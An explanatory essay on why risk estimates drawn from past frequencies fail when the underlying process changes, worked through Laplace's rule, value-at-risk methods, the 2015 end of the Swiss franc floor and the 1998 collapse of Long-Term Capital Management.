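# When frequency-based risk estimates fail because the underlying process has changed

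## How a past record becomes an estimate of risk

A frequency-based estimate is a probability calculated by counting how often an event occurred in a past record. Insurers use such estimates to price fire insurance for houses, hospitals use them to quote complication rates, and banks use them to judge what they might lose tomorrow from their losses on earlier days. The method depends on the generating process, which is the set of causes, rules and behaviour that produce the counted events. As long as that process stays the same, counting more events gives a better estimate. After a lasting change in it, called a process change, the old counts describe a process that no longer exists. Economists call this a regime change or a structural break, and such breaks contributed to the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and to the mortgage crisis of 2008. People now ask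 whether advanced AI is another such break.

### From counts to probabilities

The simplest estimate of risk is a rate, which is the number of events divided by the length of the observation period. A river that flooded 12 times in 60 years has a rate of 0.2 floods a year. If no events were observed, the estimated rate is zero, even though a machine that has never broken could still break.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a way to avoid this problem. If an event has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession puts its chance at the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) explains the reasoning with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. A ball is drawn and put back, twice, and is white both times. If only one ball in the urn is white, the chance of this result was 1/4. If both are white,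 it was certain. Laplace weights the two possibilities in proportion to those chances, at 1/5 and 4/5, and averages their predictions to get the chance of a third white ball: 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10. The rule of succession is the same calculation when the unknown chance could be anything from zero to one, with every value equally likely at the start. Laplace applied it to five thousand years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again.

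Doctors often want an upper limit on a risk instead of a best guess, and for that they use the rule of three. If no event has occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its chance per trial is about 3/n. If the true chance is p, the probability of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p passes roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications to use the rule, and advised it for series of more than 30 patients.

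If a pumping station has run for 1,000 days without a failure, Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure at 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, a day. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% a day. On Laplace's assumptions, the chance of at least one failure in the next 365 days is about 27%. At the upper bound it is about 67%, so a record of nearly three years without a failure does not rule out that a failure in the next year is more likely than not.

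When no events have been observed, the estimate also depends heavily on what the person making it believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new X-ray contrast agent given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, and Laplace's rule gives about 0.6%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Combining that figure with a 95% belief that the new risk was below 0.75%, they calculate from the same data a risk of 0.022% for the next patient and an upper bound of 0.11%.

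Choosing the highest estimate of a rate is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gives only a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Using the best estimate of that rate, which is lower, gives 5.3%.

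### Value at risk

Banks also use their records to estimate value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a stated small probability of exceeding over a stated period. In *Model Error* (1997), Katerina Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gives the standard illustration of a bank with a daily value at risk of $1 million at the 95% level, which expects to lose no more than $1 million on 95 days out of 100.

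Historical simulation, a common way to find the number, needs hardly any mathematics. In Danielsson's teaching slides *Implementing Risk Forecasts* (2025), the analyst sorts the last 1,000 daily returns on the portfolio from worst to best and takes the tenth from the bottom. Since 10 is 1% of 1,000, that return marks the 99% value at risk. In a worked example with $1,000 in one stock, it comes to about $42. An advantage of the method is that it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) cites a study in which 60% of the US banks used it. It does require the assumption that, in Danielsson's words, "history repeats itself". The estimate is always one of the losses already in the window, so it can never be worse than the worst of them.

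### What the step from past to future assumes

All these methods assume stationarity, meaning that the process will have the same statistical properties in the future as it had during the record. Laplace wrote that if someone changes the coin at each throw, the past sheds no light on the future and it would be absurd to take account of it. He also thought his odds for the next sunrise were far too low for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons, because that knowledge is stronger evidence than the count of past sunrises. His formula has no term for the chance that the process will change, though a forecaster can add one.

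No amount of past data can establish that a process will remain stationary, because the data contain no observations of the future. This is the problem of induction, usually credited to David Hume. The best-known example is in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), where a chicken's owner feeds it every day of its life and "at last wrings its neck instead".

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the pumping station fails only in severe heatwaves, and each summer either has one or does not. The 1,000 days without a failure then amount to about three trials, one per summer, and Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of failure next summer.

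Then somebody has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to count. The station might be grouped with all pumping stations, with those that use the same pump, or with those on the same stretch of coast, and each class may give a different rate. Winkler and colleagues could start from 0.15% for the new contrast agent only because they judged it to be enough like the old one.

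Danielsson and Zhou tested value at risk on American stock returns from 1926 to 2014. With 300 days of data, the 99% confidence range around the estimate ran from 0.65 to 1.49 times its value. With 5,000 days, or about twenty years, it narrowed to between 0.84 and 1.20. They also calculated that with 1,000 days of data, a loss level meant to be exceeded on 1% of days could have a 1.62% chance of being exceeded and still pass an ordinary statistical test, even if returns were independent and came from a process that never changed. A longer record makes the estimate more precise but relies more heavily on the process staying the same. Old data may come from a different process, and after a break a long window takes longer to reflect the new one.

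Finally, using the count to estimate risk assumes that someone would have seen any failures that occurred. If a failure removes the witnesses or destroys the records, a history with no failures is weaker evidence that the risk is low.

### Bad luck, heavy tails, survivors and real change

Risk estimates often fail because of bad luck in a short sample, though people are quick to blame a change in the underlying process. Suppose a model of printing press has a 1% chance of jamming on any given day. About 37% of owners will see no jams in the first 100 days, and if they divide jams by days, they will wrongly estimate the risk at zero. Another few hundred days of counting will usually correct the error.

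A stable process can also have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an outcome falls slowly as its size grows. Danielsson and Zhou define heavy tails by a power law. Among large enough losses, those x times as large are x^α times rarer, where α is the tail index. For the stocks in their data, α averaged 3.31, so each doubling of a loss makes it only about ten times rarer. Under the bell curve, going from two standard deviations to four makes a loss some 700 times rarer, and going from four to eight makes it about 50 billion times rarer. Fitting a bell curve to a heavy-tailed process will therefore badly understate tail risk, the chance of rare outcomes far worse than the usual ones.

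If a river rises above one metre in one year out of ten, above two metres in one out of forty, and above four metres in one out of 160, about 73% of its fifty-year records will contain no flood above four metres. When such a flood comes, the townspeople will wrongly conclude that the river has changed. Share prices are a real example. Simons reports that the evidence of heavy tails in daily returns on the S&P 500 index between 1980 and early 1995 came entirely from the last three months of 1987, the quarter of the crash. An analyst whose data ended that September would have found little sign of heavy tails.

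Survivor selection removes failures from the sample. Suppose each of 100 investment funds has a 10% chance of closing in any year. After ten years about 35 remain, and a researcher who looks only at those will find about 350 fund-years without a closure. Including the records of the other 65, if they still exist, would correct the estimate.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extends this worry to catastrophes that could have wiped out humanity. People can only observe a past that humanity survived, so the geological record may show too few disasters. In the paper's toy model, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an eruption occurred, given that humanity survived, is 0.05/(0.5 + 0.05), or one in eleven. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. This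 factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and the paper concludes that estimates from history deserve no confidence for events certain to kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that they left out the evidence from survival itself. Survivors do tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but a long survival is also a reason to think the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. Arithmetic on the toy model supports this. Suppose the record covers eleven periods of a million years each and contains one eruption. If the true chance of an eruption were 50% per period, humanity would have had about a 0.14% chance of surviving all eleven; if it were one in eleven, about a 39% chance. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by roughly 280 to 1. Given survival, the single eruption favours the higher rate by about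 4 to 1. Together, they favour the lower rate, which is the one plain counting gives, by about 70 to 1.

Thomas compares the situation to tossing a coin beside a dog that sometimes barks at heads. Once we know the number of heads, we learn nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. The disputed part of his argument is about what people may infer from the mere fact that they exist, and he expects disagreement there. For a long record, his reply seems stronger. With only one or two periods on record, survival is weak evidence and the estimate should stay wide, as with any small sample. Some hazards can also be checked using evidence that an extinction could not have kept us from seeing. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids near Earth instead of the craters on it.

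Process change differs from all of these problems because even a perfect record would not fix it. Suppose a crossroads has two collisions a year for ten years, and then the council removes the traffic lights. The record of twenty collisions is accurate and complete, and it covers a reasonable period. More data from before the change would make the estimate of the old collision rate more precise, but that rate would still be wrong for the junction without lights.

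In real cases, it can be hard to tell heavy tails from a change in the process. Simons imagines a bank that held $10 million in Mexican pesos on December 19, 1994. Using the past year's exchange rates and a bell curve, the bank would have estimated its two-week value at risk at $347,000 at the 99% level. Eight days later the dollar had risen from 3.47 pesos to 5, which cuts the position's value by about $3.1 million. (Simons gives the loss as $6.5 million, which does not fit those rates.) She presents the episode as a case of heavy tails and faults the bell curve. But she also grants that no model could have detected variability that was absent from the year's data, and the causes she describes point to a process change. The Mexican government had been supporting the peso by spending its foreign reserves, which ran down. The warning signs were a growing current-account deficit, short-term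 borrowing and political turmoil, none of which appears in a record of daily exchange rates.

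## The Swiss franc in 2015 and calm that depended on a policy

In Mexico, government support for the peso had kept the danger from showing in past exchange rates. The Swiss franc is a clearer example of the same mechanism because the Swiss policy had a published level and exact start and end dates. From September 2011 to January 2015, the Swiss National Bank (SNB), the country's central bank, kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. Banks that estimated their currency risk from the small movements of those years were measuring the effect of a policy that could end on any day.

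### How the floor worked

In the summer of 2011 the European debt crisis drove investors into francs, which they regard as a safe currency, and the euro fell almost to one franc. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank announced that it would no longer tolerate a rate below 1.20 francs per euro and was "prepared to buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities". That same day the euro rose from about 1.11 francs to above 1.20, according to *Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options* (2026).

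People could believe the promise because the SNB could hold the franc down by creating more francs and buying euros with them, for as long as it was willing to own more euros. Mexico had needed to hold its currency up, which took dollars it could not create.

Supply and demand set the rate above 1.20, as *Currency target zone modeling* (2015) describes, and at 1.20 the SNB's euro purchases pushed it back up. Nobody would sell a euro for 1.19 francs while the SNB was paying 1.20, so euro holders in effect had free insurance against a fall below that level. Expectations steadied the rate further. Janssen and Studer-Suter, in *The Swiss franc's honeymoon*, find that the rate behaved much as Paul Krugman's 1991 model predicts. In that model, when a currency nears its limit, traders who expect the central bank to step in stop betting against it, often before the bank has to act. Peter Bernholz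 (2015) counts only about four months out of forty in which the SNB had to intervene.

By January 2015 the rate was just above the floor and barely moving. The European Central Bank's daily reference rate was 1.201 on each of the four trading days from 9 to 14 January. On the 15th the SNB ended the policy without warning, and that day's reference rate was 1.028, a gain of about 16% for the franc. Customers of the American currency broker FXCM ended up owing it $225 million. Deutsche Bank, Citigroup and Barclays reportedly lost a combined $400 million on trading, according to Business Insider.

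### Six risk models and a thousand days

Within days, Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, tested six standard methods on the franc/euro rate. Using a window of 1,000 days and a position worth €1,000, he calculated the value at risk, the amount that losses should exceed on 1% of days.

Historical simulation takes the tenth-worst return in the window, as before. The moving-average method assumes a bell curve with the standard deviation of the returns in the window, counting every day equally. The exponentially weighted moving average does the same but gives each day 6% less weight than the day after it, so the last few weeks carry most of the weight. GARCH also assumes a bell curve, and forecasts tomorrow's variance from today's estimated variance and the square of today's return, with weights fitted to the data. Student-t GARCH replaces the bell curve with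 a distribution that has heavier tails. Extreme value theory fits a power law to only the largest losses.

| Method | 1% value at risk on 15 January | Two business days later | Implied frequency of such a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | €14.04 | €14.90 | The method gives none |
| Moving average | €11.42 | €16.19 | Once in about 3 × 10²¹⁷ years |
| Exponentially weighted | €1.59 | €89.36 | Too rare to compute |
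| GARCH | €1.71 | €123.48 | Too rare to compute |
| Student-t GARCH | €2.10 | €218.01 | Once in 2.1 million years |
| Extreme value theory | €13.90 | €15.89 | Once in 109 years |

The position actually lost about €144, between ten and ninety times the forecasts. (For Student-t GARCH, the companion page to *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* gives 13.9 million years instead of 2.1 million. Either figure is absurd for something that happened after three years.)

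The three lowest forecasts come from the methods that respond most to recent days. Two of them fell steadily between 6 and 15 January, the exponentially weighted figure from €1.93 to €1.59 and the Student-t GARCH figure from €3.30 to €2.10. The SNB's chairman, Thomas Jordan, later told its shareholders that pressure on the floor had increased enormously over the same fortnight. Jordan (2015), in *The Swiss National Bank's monetary policy*, explains that the euro was weakening because investors expected the European Central Bank to ease its policy further. As pressure on the floor grew, the exchange rate moved less, which made the position look safer.

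Traders and risk managers described the jump as up to 300 standard deviations. Under the exponentially weighted forecast, one standard deviation was about 0.07% a day, so the 15.55% jump in the logarithmic returns that Danielsson used was about 230 standard deviations. The move was large for a major currency, but the number is so high mostly because the floor had made the standard deviation tiny.

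Extreme value theory did best, and Danielsson calls its answer "somewhat reasonable", but this was partly luck. Jermann's (2016) *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor* has data for 848 trading days under the floor, so a 1,000-day window also covered about 150 earlier days, including the turbulent summer of 2011. Danielsson's tables imply a tail index of 2.32. The chance of losing more than x euros in a day is then 1% × (13.90/x)^2.32, which for the jump is about 0.0037%, or once in 109 years. With a 500-day window, entirely under the floor, the same method gives once in 4,880 years.

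Including more data from before the floor would not have fixed the estimate either. A window ending in December 2012, with about two-thirds of its days from before the floor, gives an estimate of once in 2,790 years. The January 2015 window probably produced the higher risk because a few extreme days among three years of calm made the fitted tail heavier. The best of the six estimates therefore depended on an accidental mixture of two processes.

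### Perceived and actual risk

Two business days after the jump, the 1% value at risk under Student-t GARCH was €218, which meant a one-in-a-hundred chance of the position losing more than a fifth of its value in a single day. Danielsson argues that this was as wrong as the earlier figure. The jump was so large because the floor had held the rate away from what the market considered fair value, and once the rate reached fair value, there was no gap left to close.

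He goes a little too far in adding that the jump gave no information about future risk. It showed that the floor had gone, and a floating franc moves more than a capped one. The reference rate fell another 1.5% the next day. But that is a reason to expect moves of a percent or two, which are ordinary for a floating currency, rather than another move of 16%.

The overstatement was also limited to some methods. The exponentially weighted forecast and the two GARCH forecasts rose between 56-fold and 104-fold because they give the most weight to recent days, which now included a huge return. Historical simulation barely changed, because one new extreme loss only moves the other losses down one place in the ranking.

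Danielsson calls the output of such models perceived risk and contrasts it with actual risk, which is always present but very hard to measure. In *Perceived and actual risk*, he argues that the two usually move in opposite directions. Actual risk builds up while markets are calm and falls when a crisis releases it, but the models' estimates rise only after prices have moved. For the franc, perceived risk was lowest on the morning of the jump and highest just after it. A bank that set its limits by these estimates could have taken large positions in the first week of January and would have been under pressure to cut them in the third, when it was too late to help.

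### The peso problem

Economists met the same general problem in Mexico two decades before the crisis that Simons used. From 1954 to August 1976 the Mexican government held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar. In the early 1970s peso deposits nevertheless paid more interest than dollar deposits, because the peso might be devalued. Since the record contained no devaluation after 1954, the market seemed to be making the same mistake year after year. Then the government let the peso float, and within weeks it was trading at about 20 to the dollar. Economists call this a peso problem. They usually credit the phrase to Milton Friedman, who had discussed the Mexican case before the devaluation, but nobody is sure who coined it.

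Suppose lenders correctly put the chance of a devaluation at 5% a year and expected it to cost them 37.5% of their money, as a fall from 12.5 to 20 pesos per dollar would. They would need about 1.9% a year in extra interest to break even (0.05 × 37.5%). The chance of 22 years without a devaluation would still be 32%. An economist who studied those 22 years would find that the lenders had been too pessimistic every year, even though their forecast was correct. The Philadelphia Fed (2000) says such prices make financial markets look flawed even if they are not.

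Economists usually bring up the peso problem to defend markets against the charge of irrationality. It also matters for estimating risk, because if a rational price has to include an event that is absent from the sample, an estimate made only from the sample leaves that event out. Laplace's rule would give the devaluation a chance above zero, but it would not provide an estimate of the fall's size.

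Swiss franc option prices did reflect the possibility that the floor would break. A put option on the euro with a strike price of 1.15 gives its owner the right to sell euros at 1.15 francs, which is worth nothing if the rate can never fall below the 1.20 floor. Yet Hertrich and Zimmermann (2015), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, point out that puts with strikes below the floor traded at positive prices the whole time, because some buyers thought the floor might break.

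Researchers disagree about how likely option buyers thought it was that the floor would fail. Jermann uses option prices to estimate the probability that the floor would survive the next three months. The estimate was usually below 75% in the first few months, reached 95% in August 2014 and fluctuated around 80% towards the end. Hertrich and Zimmermann's model assumes that the SNB would lower the floor instead of abolishing it. For the floor's last months, the model gives a chance of nearly 50% that the rate would fall below 1.20.

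Funke, Loermann and Moessner (2017), in *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015*, also estimate a 45 to 50% probability, from December 2014, of a rate below 1.20. This is weaker evidence that traders doubted the SNB than it looks. They fit a smooth distribution to future exchange rates and measure the share below 1.20. When the current rate is at 1.20, a roughly symmetrical distribution has about half its area below that point, whatever traders think of the SNB. In their regressions of the exchange rate and this probability, one accounts for 83% to 94% of the variation in the other.

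Jermann's lower estimates are therefore safer to use, and they are still far above those from the risk models. Even in August 2014, when confidence was highest, he finds a 5% chance of a break within three months, which amounts to about one break every five years. Option prices were a much worse guide to the size of the fall than to its probability. Hertrich and Zimmermann find that they implied a new floor near 1.15, a drop of about 4%.

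### Whether anyone could have known

After the jump, many in the market said that nobody could have predicted it. Jean-Pierre Danthine, the SNB's vice-chairman, calls such people "narrow-minded" in *SNB’s Danthine*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, and says it was "absolutely certain" that the floor would end.

Danthine had given the market a different impression. On 12 January 2015, three days before the floor was dropped, he said that the policy "must remain the pillar of our monetary policy", according to Bloomberg's *SNB Officials Eating Words Risk Long-Lasting Market Indigestion*. Jordan had called it "absolutely central" a week earlier. Both men described the floor as temporary when they later defended the decision to drop it.

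Even if the floor was certain to end, it didn't have to end in a crash. In its 2011 announcement, the SNB said that the franc was still high at 1.20 per euro and should weaken further. If it had weakened permanently, the SNB could have removed the floor with the euro at 1.30 francs, and hardly anyone would have noticed. The danger was that the policy would end while demand for francs was pushing the euro down against the floor. That wasn't certain, but there were signs of it.

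Danielsson's evidence is better than Danthine's hindsight. He points to the sharp movements of 2011, before the floor, and to the growing cost of holding the rate at 1.20, and concludes that it was "somewhat likely" that the SNB would give up. Danthine (2015) reports in *Swiss monetary policy facts... and fiction* that the SNB's foreign currency holdings rose from about 220 billion francs in August 2011 to 490 billion at the end of 2014, or roughly three-quarters of Switzerland's annual output. Bernholz's count of four months shows that the cost came in bursts, but the SNB kept the euros it bought in each burst and would lose money on them if the franc rose. None of the six models had an input for this information.

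If Jordan's account is right, the people who decided to end the floor did not know the date a month ahead. He says the SNB reviewed the floor in mid-December 2014 and kept it, because the euro's weakness had not yet cast doubt on it. Then a financial crisis in Russia forced very large purchases, and in January the euro weakened again. The SNB decided only then that it could not hold the floor without "permanent currency interventions of rapidly increasing magnitude".

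The SNB also had to keep the end date secret once it knew it. If traders learned that the floor would end on Friday, they would all buy francs at 1.20 on Thursday, and the SNB would have to sell them as many as they wanted or end the policy a day early. Traders who foresaw that would buy on Wednesday. Danthine says that any advance warning would have set off speculative attacks. A policy like this can therefore be likely to end even though outsiders can't forecast when. The economist John Kay compares betting on the floor to driving too close to the car in front, which is likely to end in a crash one day, though nobody can say when.

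A bank could have estimated what the end of the floor might cost without knowing when it would come. In August 2011, before the floor existed, the euro had fallen to almost one franc. A return to that level from 1.20 would have cut the value of a €1,000 position by about €167, somewhat more than the €144 it actually lost.

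## Copied trades and rising correlation at Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and rich individuals. It depended on the behaviour of dozens of other trading firms, many of which were copying it. The bond trader John Meriwether ran LTCM with partners who included the economists Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, and it earned its investors more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. In August 1998 it lost 44% of its capital. Its managers had assumed higher correlations than their data showed, but the correlations that summer were higher still, and prices moved much further than the managers had allowed for.

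### A bet on two oil companies

LTCM looked for pairs of assets that were worth nearly the same but had different prices. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed its partners and some of their rivals, describes one such pair in *Arbitrage*, a chapter of *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). Under a 1907 agreement, Royal Dutch received 60% of the income of the Royal Dutch/Shell oil group and Shell Transport 40%. Royal Dutch's shares should therefore have been worth 1.5 times as much in total as Shell Transport's. In 1997 they cost about 8% more than that, apparently because of how countries taxed dividends.

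LTCM bought Shell shares and sold Royal Dutch shares short, meaning it borrowed shares and sold them, to buy them back later. Suppose it paid $100 million for Shell shares and received $108 million for Royal Dutch shares with a claim on the same income. Once the 8% premium disappeared, both holdings would be worth the same, and the fund could close them and keep the $8 million difference, whatever had happened to oil prices. Financing the position cost more than the dividends brought in, but LTCM expected a change in British tax law to shrink the premium. However, the premium could grow first. If it reached 17% while Shell's price stayed the same, the fund would have a paper loss of $9 million.

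Profits on such trades were tiny compared with the sums involved, so LTCM borrowed most of the money. One $5 billion bet on interest rates made $35 million, or 0.7%. Because the fund had put up only $100–125 million of its own capital, this was a return of 28–35% in eight months or less. In early 1998 the fund's assets were about 27 times its capital, so a net loss of less than 4% on those assets would have wiped out the capital.

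### The risk model and its safety margin

LTCM calculated its value at risk from how much each position usually moved and from the correlations between positions. Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. At 1 they move in step, and at 0 a rise in one doesn't help predict whether the other will rise or fall.

In five years of data, the correlations between LTCM's positions were typically 0.1 or lower. This seemed reasonable, since nothing obvious connected the Royal Dutch premium to Italian government bonds or American mortgages. The partners knew that other firms held similar positions and that this could make the positions move together, so they used correlations of about 0.3 in their analyses.

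LTCM also raised its risk estimates for single positions. Many of its trades were bets on swap spreads. A swap is a contract to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. The swap spread is the gap between the swap's fixed rate and the yield on a similar government bond. The dollar swap spread had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points a year, but LTCM used 0.15. With these margins, the model's estimate of the fund's annual volatility was 14.5%. The actual figure had been 11%, and LTCM had told its investors to expect 20%.

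These figures come from the partners, who had an interest in showing that they had been careful. But MacKenzie found hardly anyone, inside or outside the fund, who had provably called it reckless before the crisis.

A portfolio split equally between 20 positions, each with the same standard deviation, shows the effect of correlation. The portfolio's variance, as a share of one position's variance, is the average correlation over all 400 ordered pairs of positions. In 20 of these pairs a position is matched with itself, so the correlation is 1, and in the other 380 it is r. The average is (20 + 380r)/400, or (1 + 19r)/20, and its square root is the portfolio's risk as a share of one position's risk.

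| Correlation | Portfolio risk as a share of one position's | Number of unrelated positions with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of holding 20 positions instead of seven. LTCM's assumption of 0.3 provided a safety margin because it raised the estimated risk by half compared with 0.1. At 0.7, holding 20 positions protects the fund little better than holding one.

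### August 1998

Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued its currency on 17 August. LTCM had little money in Russia, but the default started a flight to quality, in which investors everywhere sold risky or hard-to-sell assets and bought safe ones. In most of its pairs, LTCM owned the riskier asset and had sold the safer one short. On 21 August it lost $550 million, as swap spreads widened in the United States and Britain and a merger it had bet on fell through. Its capital fell from $4.1 billion to $2.3 billion in August, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), a report by the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. Richard Leahy, a partner at LTCM, told MacKenzie that correlations between the fund's positions had jumped to around 0.7.

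Higher correlation explains only a small part of the loss. A volatility of 14.5% a year is about 4.2% a month (14.5% divided by the square root of 12), so a 44% loss was about 10 standard deviations under the fund's own model. In the 20-position portfolio, a rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the risk by 1.46, which would raise the monthly standard deviation to 6.1%. The loss would still be about 7 standard deviations, which under a bell curve should happen about once in 300 billion years. Even if all the positions had been perfectly correlated, the loss would have been about 6 standard deviations.

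Single positions must therefore have moved much further than the record suggested. For the loss to count as a three-standard-deviation event at a correlation of 0.7, each position's usual movement would have to be 2.4 times what LTCM assumed. This figure is rough because the fund's positions were not equal in size, but market data also show unusually large moves. The dollar swap spread rose from an average of 0.41 percentage points in June and July to 0.64 in September. LTCM's estimate put one standard deviation over two and a half months at about 0.07 points, so the rise of 0.23 points was more than three standard deviations. The Royal Dutch premium at times passed 17%, more than double its 1997 level.

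Michael Mussa, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, described the movements to The Independent as "ten standard deviations out" and as something a model would predict once in a thousand years. Those claims are very different, because under a bell curve a monthly loss of ten standard deviations should occur about once in 10²² years.

### How selling led to more selling

LTCM knew that spreads could widen before they narrowed. Its partners expected other traders to see any widening as a bargain and limit it by buying, but those traders sold instead.

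MacKenzie argues that traders sold because so many of them held the same positions. LTCM's profits had attracted imitators. Meriwether recalled that traders elsewhere were asked why they couldn't make $2 billion a year too. In January 1998, a new fund called Convergence Asset Management raised $700 million in one month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. LTCM tried to hide its trades, but rivals who saw one half of a paired trade could often guess the other. Costas Kaplanis, who ran arbitrage trading at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, said that by 1998 many of these positions had become "consensus trades".

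The selling began before the Russian default. On 7 July Salomon announced the closure of its American arbitrage desk, which was down about $200 million for the year. It assigned the sale of the positions to a department that was not accountable for the losses and sold quickly. According to Kaplanis, every fund with the same trades lost money as a result. After the default, firms with losses in Russia sold their other holdings to raise cash. A large British bank that had bet on narrower sterling swap spreads closed its position when the spreads widened, which widened them further for Salomon and LTCM. Some hedge funds sold because they expected their investors to leave if they reported a loss of about 15%, even though their managers still believed in the trades.

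Traders' reactions can reduce or amplify the effect of bad news on a spread. Suppose the news alone would widen the spread by 10 points, and traders' reactions add k points for every point of the final widening, T. Then T = 10 + kT, so T = 10/(1 − k). If traders buy when the spread widens, k might be −0.5, and the spread widens by only 6.7 points. If they sell, k might be 0.5, and it widens by 20 points. As k approaches 1, the widening grows without limit.

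Economists call this endogenous risk because it comes from the reactions of people in the market as well as from outside events. It explains both the larger price moves and the higher correlation that the arithmetic requires. Forced selling makes each price move further, and a firm that loses on one trade may sell all its others, so otherwise unrelated prices begin to move together.

The copying may also explain why the record looked so safe. While new imitators kept arriving, their purchases of the assets LTCM already held probably helped prices converge sooner. Part of the calm in the five years of data may therefore have come from the build-up of the positions that later made the market dangerous.

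The fund survived the August loss with cash and credit to spare, and its trades now offered larger profits than before to anyone who could wait. On 2 September Meriwether sent investors a fax that reported the loss and invited them to put in more money, and within minutes it was on the internet. Traders then began to avoid anything LTCM might have to sell. That day the price of hurricane bonds, which pay less if a hurricane causes heavy insurance losses, fell by 20%. Hurricanes had not become any more likely, but people knew that LTCM owned some of the bonds.

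The banks on the other side of LTCM's contracts also had a reason to set prices that hurt the fund. They could demand collateral whenever prices moved against LTCM, and with hardly any trading, they had a lot of freedom to set those prices. A price that was bad for LTCM would leave them with more collateral when it failed. Such demands cost the fund about $1 billion on stock-index options alone, nearly half of its September losses. On 23 September, in talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen banks agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

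### Was it the copying?

A flight to quality would have hurt LTCM even if nobody had copied its trades. To separate the effects of the flight to quality from those of copying, MacKenzie looks for trades that the two would have affected differently. If investors fear bank failures, swap spreads should widen everywhere. Forced selling by arbitrageurs should add to the widening in countries where they had bet on narrower spreads, and reduce it where they had bet on wider ones.

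| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | Average, June–July 1998 | Average, September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Narrower | 0.52 points | 0.92 points | 0.40 |
| United States | Narrower | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| France | Wider | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The pattern fits, though less strongly in proportional terms, because the French spread started low and rose by 35%, compared with 56% for the American spread. The British and American spreads still rose the most.

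Long-term options on stock indices give a similar result. LTCM had sold five-year options on the main American, British, French, Swiss and German indices. The volatility traders assumed when pricing these options rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points. For the Japanese index, on which LTCM had not sold options, it rose by 4.7 points. MacKenzie could get price data for nine of the fund's thirteen major positions, and all nine moved as his account predicts. A flight to quality does not explain five of these moves, and may not explain the other four.

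This is good evidence that prices moved most where LTCM and similar firms were exposed, but it is less clear that copying was the reason. The price data come from the partners' next fund, JWM Partners, and the tables compare early summer with September, when the whole market knew that LTCM was in trouble. MacKenzie acknowledges that traders avoiding or exploiting LTCM would have produced the same pattern as imitators selling their positions. The best evidence for the role of imitators in August itself is the testimony of traders such as Kaplanis, who had worked at one of the rival firms.

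MacKenzie also compares 1998 with September 2001, when the terrorist attacks caused another flight to quality. JWM Partners, whose positions were similar to Long-Term Capital's but much smaller, roughly broke even that month, and no big hedge fund failed. The traders he interviewed thought that perhaps a tenth as much money was in such trades as in 1998. The comparison supports his account, but JWM had also borrowed less, so its better result could reflect lower debt as well as less copying.

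The President's Working Group mainly emphasized debt. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital by 36%, but it apparently kept its positions the same size. If it had kept that money, the August loss of $1.8 billion would have been about 26% of its capital instead of 44%. Scholes, who was on the fund's board, has since said that its risk and leverage were unsustainable (*LTCM had 'too much risk to be sustainable' says Myron Scholes*, Risk.net).

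MacKenzie replies that the five largest investment banks had an average leverage of 27 to 1, the same as LTCM's, and that blaming leverage is like blaming a plane crash on the plane having taken off. He is right that LTCM's own debt cannot explain why prices moved so far, but debt throughout the market can, because paper losses force indebted investors to sell. The Royal Dutch premium disappeared by the spring of 2001, and an investor who had made the same bet with little borrowed money could have waited until then.

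The finance professor Philippe Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, faults LTCM for relying on too short a history and concentrating its risks. The fund also used the same estimates of volatility and correlation to choose its positions and to measure their risk, which biases the measurement. If 100 possible trades are equally risky, some will look safer than others in any five years of data by luck. A fund that picks the 20 safest-looking ones will underestimate its risk.

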